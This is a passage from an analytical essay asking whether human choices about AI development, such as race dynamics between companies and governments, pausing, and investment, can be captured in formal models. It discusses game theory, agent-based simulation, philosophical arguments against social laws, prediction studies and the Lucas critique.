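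Jones also notes that rich and poor people would choose differently. If everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, γ is 2 and δ is 1%, his formula implies that a person with average American consumption would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone with half as much would run it for about 11.5 years, and someone with twice as much would not run it at all. So even if everyone shares the same attitude to risk, society has no single preferred T until somebody decides how much weight to give each person's interests. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary on the paper, calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision "a big if!"

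Jones asks when people should stop but does not address how they would do so. Anyone who uses the result as a forecast must also assume that people will stop when it is optimal in the model to do so.

### Racing to the Precipice

Companies and governments make these decisions while watching each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

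- Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

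Armstrong and colleagues then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each team does what best serves its goals, given what it expects the others to do.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

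s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
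| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In this model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams and less likely when there is less enmity between them. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same, whereas teams without this information have no reason to take more risk than average.

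The model calculates each team's safety level, but the modeller has to choose the level of enmity between teams, e. Halving e reduces the chance of disaster for two uninformed teams from 50% to zero. Nobody has measured how much one AI company would dislike another succeeding, so the most important human input is still a guess.

### A game with two outcomes

A smaller game shows a further difficulty. Two sides each decide whether to pause AI development or race. In each cell, the first number is what "you" get and the second is what the other side gets:

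| | Other side pauses | Other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma over AI development, two sides each choose whether to race or pause. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused. A modeller who knows the payoffs can therefore predict what both sides will do without knowing what they think of each other.

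Now suppose that whoever races alone also fears causing a disaster, which lowers the 4 to 2. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because 1 is more than 0. But pausing is now the best response to a rival that pauses, because 3 is more than 2. "All pause" and "all race" are both equilibria, and game theorists call this a stag hunt. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each side in effect tosses a coin, but it is unstable, because the slightest lean either way gives the other side a reason to follow.)

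Each side's choice now depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other side pausing. The expected payoff is 3p for pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing, so pausing is better only if p is above 50%. If the fear of disaster is weaker and lowers the payoff for racing while the other side pauses from 4 to 2.9 instead of 2, p has to be above about 91%.

The payoffs therefore no longer determine the outcome. Two worlds could have the same technology, rivals and fear of disaster, and one could pause while the other raced, only because people in them expected different things of each other. A modeller has to enter p by hand to get a forecast from the game. p is also hard to estimate, because what each side expects the other to do depends on what it thinks the other expects of it.

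A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces such invented payoffs with probabilities of catastrophe. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), both get 0. If only one side builds it, the AI causes a catastrophe with probability q, in which case both get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other side gets L for losing. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is still q.

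Racing alone is then worth (1 − q)W + qD. Once this falls below 0, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses. The switch happens at

q = W / (W + |D|)

If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when q, the risk that racing causes a catastrophe, passes 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because the risk is q whether or not the second country joins, and joining gives it a chance of winning. Above the threshold there are therefore two equilibria, one in which both countries race and one in which neither does. Roussel and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that racing is not always a country's best strategy, and they argue in their summary, *The Selfish Moratorium*, that self-interest favours a moratorium under certain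 conditions.

The LessWrong post claims only that an agreement would be possible in this sense, and its author thinks the hard part would be assuring each side that the other was complying. The assurance needed can be calculated from the model's payoffs. If W is 1, L is −1 and D is −9, then at q = 12%, just past the switch, a side should pause only if it is more than 81% sure that the other will. At q = 20%, being 44% sure is enough.

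The post also points out that L does not affect where the switch happens, so fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but L does affect how much trust a pause requires. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the required trust rises from 44% to 71%. A government that dreads its rival's victory might therefore race even when a mutual pause is possible and both sides would prefer it.

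### Disagreement about which game it is

People who call AI an arms race usually have in mind payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. According to Lawfare, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. But pausing leads to certain defeat only if the rival keeps going. In a stag hunt, where each side does best if both pause, fear of defeat explains why a race continues once both sides expect one, but not why they must expect one in the first place.

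In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interests. She imagines a room of champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because playing chess wins them nothing there. AI companies may likewise be racing in a situation that does not reward the winner. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

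Her distinction makes it hard to infer the payoffs from companies' behavior. "Both race" is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so if every company races, that is consistent with either game. It is also consistent with her suggestion that the players have misjudged their interests. An observer would have to see what a company does when it is confident that its rivals will stop, and so far no company has been in that position.

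The payoffs are also in dispute. In an earlier essay in Time, Grace argued that the winner of the race may be the AI itself, and that the game depends on facts such as how much safety a slower pace would add. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions how much a country would gain even by winning. China might start a preventive war before the United States won, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. Each of these possibilities would lower W.

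In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader suggested that a leader who built superintelligence quickly might live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers do not think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might. If so, a company and its government could value the same outcomes differently, and so be playing different games. The author also conceded that if a loser's badly designed AI could still cause a catastrophe after someone else had won, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

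A modeller who picks one of these games has therefore settled much of the argument before calculating anything. Grace worries about the consequences of picking the wrong one, because people who believe they are in an arms race use that belief to justify imposing great risks on others. They also give up on coordination because they assume their rivals could never be persuaded.

### Simulating many decision-makers

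Games of this kind usually have a few players who all reason alike. An agent-based model represents each company, government or worker separately, with its own aims, information and decision rule. A computer applies these rules round after round, and the modeller observes the overall outcome rather than solving for an equilibrium.

A toy version fits in a paragraph. Ten AI companies are racing, and each will pause once a certain number of the others have paused. For one company that number is 0, for the next it is 1, and so on up to 9. In the first round, the company with 0 pauses. That satisfies the company with 1, then the company with 2, and after ten rounds all of them have paused. Now make one change, so that the company with 1 needs 2 others instead. The company with 0 still pauses, but nobody else is satisfied with just one, and nine companies race on. The average number has gone from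 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of companies that pause has gone from ten to one. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same construction in the 1970s to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical crowd does not.)

The example gives a reason to simulate companies individually, because no parameter for the average company's willingness to pause could have predicted the difference. But a forecaster would have to know each company's willingness almost exactly, and companies do not publish such a number and may not know it themselves.

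Jonas Kgomo, Echo Huang and colleagues have proposed building agent-based simulations of AI policy in a project called Explore Policy. They want the simulations to have separate agents for researchers, companies, governments, workers and consumers, and to let users start from an outcome and search for paths to it. They complain that economists at the Threshold 2030 conference asked how the existing economy would respond to AI but paid less attention to how its structure might change, for instance if people set up tiny businesses that relied on AI instead of looking for employers.

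Kgomo, Huang and colleagues illustrate their idea with two societies that adopt AI, one fairly equal and one very unequal. Over five years inequality falls in the equal society and rises in the unequal one, and by the third year neither can change course. They say plainly that these results do not come from real simulations, so the numbers are illustrations and are not evidence about AI policy. Even so, the numbers appear in tables under labels such as "Finding", which invites the misunderstanding that titotal complained about in the model behind *AI 2027*.

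The case that such simulations would work rests on two precedents. In Smallville, a virtual town built by Stanford researchers, 25 AI-driven characters behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted from their individual descriptions. In 2005, a programming error in the online game World of Warcraft let a virtual disease spread among millions of players. Ordinary epidemic models fail to capture the players' varied reactions because these models assume that everybody mixes evenly.

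Both precedents are limited evidence that human decisions can be modelled. Smallville shows that simulated people can surprise their makers, but a surprising simulation is not necessarily accurate. The World of Warcraft episode was closer to an exercise with human players than to a simulation of them, because the players made their own decisions. Like the example of the ten companies, it supports the view that differences between people matter, but it doesn't show that a modeller can specify the right differences. Epidemic modellers can check their rules against many outbreaks, whereas modellers of AI development have only a handful of leading companies with a single shared history.

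### Calculation and deliberation

A critic can object that nobody in any of these models chooses anything. In *GATE*, for example, Epoch AI finds the planner's decisions by gradient descent. A program starts with a guess for five numbers in each of about 160 years, some 800 in all, and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the total in the planner's formula until it stops rising. Nothing in this procedure represents hesitation, a change of mind, or doubt about whether a fully automated economy is worth having.

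Modellers reply that they can add whatever is missing, and they have already added a lot. One option in Epoch AI's model gives the planner beliefs that change with evidence. The planner might start out thinking that AI is equally likely to automate everything or stall at 30% of tasks, then drop the second possibility once AI passes 30%. Another option makes the planner underestimate the returns to research and stick to a plan based on that estimate, even as results keep turning out better than it expected. Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving each pair of teams its own level of enmity and making their knowledge of one another uncertain. A modeller could also add loyalty, panic or a desire for fame.

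This is a good answer to the complaint that such models only have room for cold and perfectly informed calculators. But every addition gives the modeller another number to choose, and modellers can seldom infer the right numbers from behaviour. Suppose a company in the small game pauses. At least three explanations fit, and they lead to different forecasts. The company may value racing alone at 2 and be 60% sure that its rival will pause, in which case it would go on pausing if its trust in the rival fell by five percentage points. It may value racing alone at 2.9 and be 95% sure, in which case the same fall would lead it to race. Or racing alone may be worth 4 to it and it has misread its own interests, in which case it would race as soon as somebody pointed out the mistake.

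Potlogea and Ho ran into the same problem when they tried to explain the missing trillions of investment. A modeller with enough biases and fears to choose from can explain almost any level of investment after the fact, but this does little to help predict future levels. Better evidence on how individuals behave would narrow the choice, to the extent that their behaviour is regular enough to measure.

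Even with these additions, the modeller also has to decide which possibilities to include. Epoch AI's uncertain planner can learn whether AI will stall, but not that AI is dangerous, because only the first is on its list of possibilities. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can only choose s. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that real teams build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but their modelled teams can do none of this. A modeller could easily add merging as an option with a payoff, and the teams would then merge whenever that gave them a higher payoff. But Armstrong and colleagues had to think of merging themselves, because they could not have found it by calculating the best s.

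## Whether human action has laws or constants

Several twentieth-century thinkers held that models could not capture human choice, however many options and motives modellers added, because human action does not follow the kind of laws that a calculation needs. If they are right, their argument supports claim (a), that choice cannot be formalised at all.

Ludwig von Mises, Karl Popper, Donald Davidson and Alasdair MacIntyre each gave a different reason for thinking that laws do not govern human affairs. They use "law" roughly as a physicist does, to mean a statement that holds without exception under stated conditions and also covers cases nobody has observed. A forecaster may not need such laws.

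### Mises on constant relations

The bluntest argument comes from the economist Ludwig von Mises (1949), in *Human Action*:

1. Measuring a relationship, as opposed to recording an event, requires the relationship to be constant.
2. Physicists and chemists find constant relations through experiments that change one factor and hold the others still.
3. Nobody can experiment on human action in this way, and it contains no constant relations to find.
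4. Statistics about human action are therefore history. They record what particular people did at a particular time, and nobody can use them to measure what will happen elsewhere.

Mises thought that economic measurements could not be generalized the way engineering ones can. Engineers can calculate how thick a steel plate must be to stop a bullet from a Winchester rifle at 300 yards, and the answer holds everywhere. But if a statistician found that the supply of potatoes in Atlantis rose by 10% and the price then fell by 8%, Mises held that we could not infer anything from this about potatoes in another country or another year. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* he dismissed econometrics, the statistical study of economic relationships, as "a childish play with figures". He would presumably have treated the measured growth in AI training costs as a fact about a few companies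 in a few years.

Mises thought economists could deduce universal truths from the concept of action, but that these truths contain no quantities. Judging how much each factor matters in a particular case requires what he called understanding, a skill that historians apply to the past and speculators to the future. His view therefore allows people to judge what a company's board will probably do, but not to call that judgement a measurement.

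Premise 3 is partly outdated, since economists and psychologists now run thousands of experiments on human choices. But they cannot experiment on whether a government halts AI development, so Mises's point about experiments mostly holds for the decisions that matter here.

The bigger weakness in Mises's argument is its step from "no constants" to "no measurement", because a relationship can vary and still stay within limits. Mises insisted that even approximate estimates were impossible because there were no constants, not because techniques were poor. But if studies of twenty countries find that a 10% rise in the potato supply lowers the price by between 5% and 12%, a forecaster in another country has a useful range, without assuming that any number is the same everywhere. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who defends the search for social laws, complains that opponents hold social science to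 a highly idealised picture of laws, which they wrongly attribute to the natural sciences.

The range is reliable only to the extent that the new country resembles the other twenty. Daniel Little, in *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences* (1993), distinguishes regularities that govern events from regularities that are only the observable result of underlying causes, and he puts all social regularities in the second group. The growth of AI spending fits his description, because nothing in the trend itself would sustain it if investors or boards changed their minds. This supports claim (b), that no fixed number stays valid, and leaves claim (a) with little support.

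### Popper on knowledge nobody has yet

Popper thought he could show "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was aimed at Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of historical development:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
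3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Someone who could state a future discovery would already have made it, so it would no longer be in the future. MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, hub and spokes, and in doing so invents it.

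Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument relies on a trick of definition. A professor could tell students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. That reason is true by definition, but it doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. Popper likewise defines future knowledge as what people do not know yet, which leaves open how much of it there will be and whether it will matter. The article still expects unforeseen discoveries to change history, as they always have, so Popper's conclusion remains a well-supported expectation but not a logical certainty.

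A forecaster can accept that expectation and still predict when a discovery will come without knowing what it is. At the start of the twentieth century, as Mises Wire points out, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build it. Forecasters can even predict discoveries that nobody can describe. If major advances in algorithms arrived at random, on average once every two years, the chance of at least one in the next three years would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. METR's equation likewise gives a rate of improvement without specifying what researchers find. MacIntyre himself accepts, as a statistical regularity, that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

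MacIntyre also tried to support Popper's case with mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the statement is provable. MacIntyre concluded that no program could pick out even some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that is always right about every statement. It is compatible with a program that is right about some statements or gives each one a probability.

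Forecasts of discoveries made in this way can still be poor, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress showed. Popper's argument is also stronger when the new idea affects what people decide. For example, an easy way to verify that a rival has stopped training would raise each side's trust in the other in the stag hunt and could turn a race into a pause. A modeller can allow for this idea because people are already looking for it. If nobody has had an idea yet, the modeller can't say which parameter it would change, or whether the model contains that parameter.

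Popper thought his argument still allowed some social forecasts. Economists could test their theories by predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

### Donald Davidson on reasons and causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson (not the Tom Davidson of the Full Takeoff Model) started from a puzzle about how decisions fit into a physical world. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, accepted three principles that seem to conflict:

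1. Some mental events cause physical events, and the reverse. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, decisions and calculations were among the causes.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
3. No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

His solution was that every such mental event is also a physical event, and that laws apply to events only under a particular description. A board member's decision to freeze spending, for example, is also an event in a brain. It falls under the laws of physics when it is described as a brain event, but under no strict law when it is described as a decision. Even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world could not, from that knowledge alone, predict a single decision described as a decision.

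The case for principle 3 rests on how people find out what others think. Suppose a psychologist tries to define belief in life on Mars purely by behaviour, perhaps as answering "yes" when asked whether it exists. This works only if the person understands English, heard the question and meant to answer honestly, and each of these conditions involves another mental state. A belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires, and there is no limit to how many may matter. Observers also have to interpret a person as reasonably consistent to say what the person believes at all, so they keep revising their view of each belief to make sense of the whole. Physical measurement does not depend on any such standard of rationality. Davidson concluded that mental and physical descriptions of people can never match exactly, though he said his argument did not deserve to be called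 a proof.

McGinn's conclusion in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?* applies only to strict laws, which he separates from generalisations that hold with some probability or "other things being equal". Donald Davidson had already conceded that these looser generalisations work. He wrote that if mental events of one kind have usually accompanied physical events of another, that is often good reason to expect them to keep doing so at roughly the same rate. He supposed that most practical knowledge and most science are of this looser kind. For example, geologists can identify dangerous hillsides without having a strict law stated in terms of landslides.

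Davidson's argument does limit how far a modeller can improve a forecast of decisions by adding psychological detail. In physics, an exception to a rule often shows which physical condition to add, so physicists can keep making the rule more precise. With decisions, each added condition ("unless the board panics", "unless it distrusts the evidence") needs its own qualifications, so there will still be exceptions however many conditions the modeller adds. But *Mental Events* does not estimate how large the remaining error is. It could be 2% or 50%, and only a record of forecasts can show which.

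### MacIntyre on unpredictability in social life

MacIntyre went further into the details than the others. Chapter 8 of his *After Virtue* (1981) attacks managers and officials who claim authority because they supposedly know the laws of social behaviour. He argued that human affairs have four permanent sources of unpredictability:

- radically new ideas, for Popper's reasons;
- decisions that people have not yet made, including those of anyone who tries to predict the rest;
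- the game-like character of social life, in which people try to predict each other and to avoid being predicted;
- pure accident, such as the cold that Napoleon had at Waterloo.

This unpredictability does not require a mysterious kind of free will. MacIntyre imagined computers that compete, cooperate and make decisions. Every movement inside them would have a mechanical explanation, yet they would still be unpredictable in all four ways.

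The point about games applies most directly to models of an AI race. Players who want to win have a reason to mislead their rivals, and whatever misleads a rival will usually mislead a modeller too. Players also take part in several games at once. A union leader in a wage negotiation may be hoping for a job with the employer, while the official across the table plans to run for office. Real players also do not know in advance which game they are in. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although General Lee, surely the better general, lost. The player knows which units will take part, where and for how long, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight that battle.

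MacIntyre's main example is a computer simulation of the Vietnam War that Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell published in 1968, using generalisations from a study of the Anglo-German naval race before 1914. They relied on official American figures, some of which the military had falsified, and then the Tet offensive proved their predictions wrong. In response, they considered how later studies could include the factors behind Tet. MacIntyre thought this missed the problem, because a complete list of the relevant factors can be written only after the event. Any model of an AI race depends on drawing up such a list in advance.

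MacIntyre argued that the generalisations of social science differ from those of physics even when both are probabilistic. Physicists who study gases use probabilities, he pointed out, but they can say exactly when their generalisations hold and will give them up if the results disagree. Social scientists go on using theirs despite known exceptions. For example, they have kept the well-known thesis that revolutions break out when a period of rising expectations ends in disappointment, although critics cite Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as counterexamples. In his view, such generalisations hold at most "characteristically and for the most part".

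MacIntyre is right that calling a generalisation probabilistic does not make it a law, but forecasts can be useful without laws. If a forecaster gives many different events a 20% chance and about a fifth of them happen, the forecasts are well calibrated and a reader can bet on them. MacIntyre's own evidence supports this point. He cites a study of growth forecasts made for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which sophisticated economic methods did worse than assuming the average growth of the past ten years. He presents this as a failure of prediction, but the more accurate method also predicted human behaviour, using a single number.

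In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had argued that scientific explanation of social life is bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this and noted that it would rule out any social science. In the more moderate *After Virtue*, MacIntyre defends what social scientists have found and denies only that their findings are laws. He also lists kinds of behaviour that people can predict well, including daily routines and shared expectations. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they had not agreed on a place, most chose Grand Central Station. Such shared expectations could sometimes supply the missing p in the stag hunt, the probability each side assigns to the other's pausing.

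His objection to closed lists still holds even if forecasters are well calibrated. A forecaster can assign 10% to "something else", and something unlisted may happen that often, but the forecaster cannot calculate what would follow.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The philosophers leave open how well anyone can predict people's lives in practice, and one large test had discouraging results. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, describes the test, called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, most of them with unmarried parents. Researchers had followed the children from birth and recorded almost 13,000 variables by the time they were nine. Using these data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the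 child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household was evicted or fell into material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

The teams could see some of the families' outcomes at age 15, and the organisers held back the rest to score the predictions:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

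R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, for everyone, the average among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. With an R² of 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

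The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, which summarises a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the models as "only slightly better" than chance. The original paper's comparison with a simple statistical model is more telling. Even with thousands more variables and modern machine learning, the best entries barely beat that model, which used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

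Sunstein draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that some systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to predict them. He thinks human lives are like this, and that whether two people fall in love may depend on the weather that morning as well as their childhoods. But he attributes the difficulty to missing data and concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict them, so his claim is much weaker than (a).

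The Challenge is also limited evidence about choice, because eviction and job loss often result from other people's decisions and the teams had to predict six years ahead from survey answers. A low R² doesn't rule out good forecasts for a whole group. Suppose exactly 6% of families will face eviction and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the others. A forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance gets an R² of 0 and is exactly right about the total. Sunstein likewise accepts that a powerful AI might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome it can't predict outright.

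### Language models that predict choices

Psychologists have had more success predicting people's decisions in simple experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices in tasks that included gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. The researchers then used Centaur to predict the choices of participants whose records they had left out of the training.

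Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that on a typical trial Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^(−0.44)), and the specialised models gave it about 57%. Centaur also did better than those models when the researchers changed the story used to present a task.

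Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur still beat the specialised models on some of them. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers and does not need to understand the task. Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral dilemmas. People's judgements shifted a lot, while those of language models, including Centaur, shifted much less.

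A poor theory of the mind can still predict well, so the digit test matters little to a forecaster. The other two criticisms are more serious because they suggest that Centaur may fail in new situations, and a decision about whether to stop developing AI would be very new. Centaur's participants also chose from a short list of options that an experimenter had written, usually many times and for small stakes. Within those limits, Centaur is a counterexample to the broadest version of (a), because it is a formal system that predicts human choices better than the rival models do without needing a strict psychological law. A 64% probability is also far from certainty, roughly as Donald Davidson would have expected.

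Language models can do better at predicting averages. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments, many of which tested whether a message changed people's opinions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the effects on real participants, although GPT-4 tended to overestimate their size. Each effect is an average over hundreds or thousands of people, which is usually easier to predict than one person's response.

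### Many decisions and few decisions

In the nineteenth century, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle noticed that people posted about the same number of letters without an address every year. He took regularities like this as evidence that laws govern human action. Mises later singled him out as the leading example of that mistake. Probability theory explains the regularity without any such law. If N people each do something with probability p, independently of one another, the number who do it will be close to Np, typically differing by about √(Np(1 − p)), even if their reasons vary widely.

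Suppose a million customers of an AI company each have a 20% chance of cancelling their subscription this year. About 200,000 will cancel, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about 400. Now suppose the heads of five AI companies each have a 20% chance of freezing spending. The expected number is one, but there is a 33% chance that none of them freezes spending, a 41% chance that one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Each individual decision is as uncertain in the first case as in the second, but with only five decisions the errors have little chance to cancel out.

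Independence matters as much as numbers. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's decisions, the typical error in the share who act is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ) )

With a million independent customers, this is 0.04 percentage points. If their decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because they all read the same news, it rises to about 13 percentage points, and adding another million customers would hardly reduce it.

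AI companies are few, and their decisions are far from independent, because they watch each other, compete for the same investors and answer to some of the same governments. The largest training run stops growing only if every company able to build a larger one holds back. If there are five such companies, each with a 20% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all do whatever the first one does, it is 1 in 5. Even a perfect estimate of each company's probability would therefore leave the forecast uncertain by a factor of more than 600. If a single government could order a halt, the outcome would depend on one decision, with no others to average it with.

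A small number of decision-makers can still be predictable. If competition and investors push hard enough against a freeze, the chance of one may be close to zero for every company, which would make the forecast reliable even with few companies. Forecasters can also study five people far more closely than a million, but they cannot easily check their conclusions because they cannot rerun the decision.

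Modellers of AI development therefore have better grounds for representing some human choices as parameters than others. Subscription revenue and the output of thousands of researchers come from many separate decisions, while spending on the largest training run comes from a handful. Even with many decisions, the total is predictable only if p, the probability of each choice, is stable. Having many decisions is no reason to expect p to stay at 20% after the price goes up or a government changes the rules.

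## Whether fitted trends hold when decisions change

People respond to new prices and rules, so a number that described their choices last year may be wrong next year. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this familiar problem into a general argument against the models that governments used to compare economic policies. His argument is the best-developed case for claim (b), that a modeller can put a number on choice but the number does not stay valid.

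### Lucas's critique

In simplified form, the models that Lucas criticised were equations of this kind:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ) + chance

θ stands for all the parameters that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they entered each in turn and kept θ the same. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that θ would not stay the same:

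1. The equations describe decisions that are best for the people who make them, given what those people expect.
2. When policy changes, people expect different things, and different decisions become best.
3. A change of policy therefore changes the equations.

One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The leading models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas explained the pattern by a mistake that sellers make. A seller who sees a higher price cannot tell at first whether demand for that product has risen or all prices have gone up, and so produces somewhat more. His equation amounts to

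extra output = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (inflation − expected inflation)

β is how readily sellers shift production from one period to another. τ² is how much prices vary from one market to another, and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is.

Suppose β is 1 and τ² equals σ², so the fraction is ½. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist with years of such data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output. But if the government relies on this and holds inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect 4%, the bracket falls to zero and the extra output disappears. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, so that σ² triples, the fraction falls to ¼, and a surprise of the same size has only half its former effect.

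The error can be large. Two economists had estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment would increase investment, assuming that companies regarded any tax change as permanent. But governments often meant such credits to be temporary, and a company that expects a credit to end has a reason to buy equipment before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit that was usually off for five years and then on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted, and that a frequent credit that never lasted would raise it about 7 times as much. He thought slower adjustment by companies would probably reduce these figures somewhat.

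Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, and attributed it partly to forecasters who kept correcting the equations as new data came in. But this success did not show what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, when AI forecasters revise a doubling time after every new system, a run of good forecasts is hardly evidence about the effect of a spending freeze.

Lucas also distinguished between rules and improvised decisions. People can adapt to a rule they understand, so economists have some hope of predicting how. If a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern slowly or not at all, and Lucas thought no conceivable model could forecast their response. He concluded that governments that want to know how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence".

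Lucas's argument shows that a fitted relation can shift, but not by how much. Many Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. A forecaster can therefore accept the argument and still expect a particular trend to hold after a particular change of policy.

### Moore's Law and the engineers

The same issue came up in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued on a shared blog about how abruptly advanced AI would speed up growth. Hanson inferred from earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrivals of farming and industry, that the next one might leave the world economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were superficial. He was more interested in whether an innovation improved the process of innovation itself, as sex did for evolution and science did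 for human thought. He thought an AI able to redesign itself would do this more thoroughly than anything before it.

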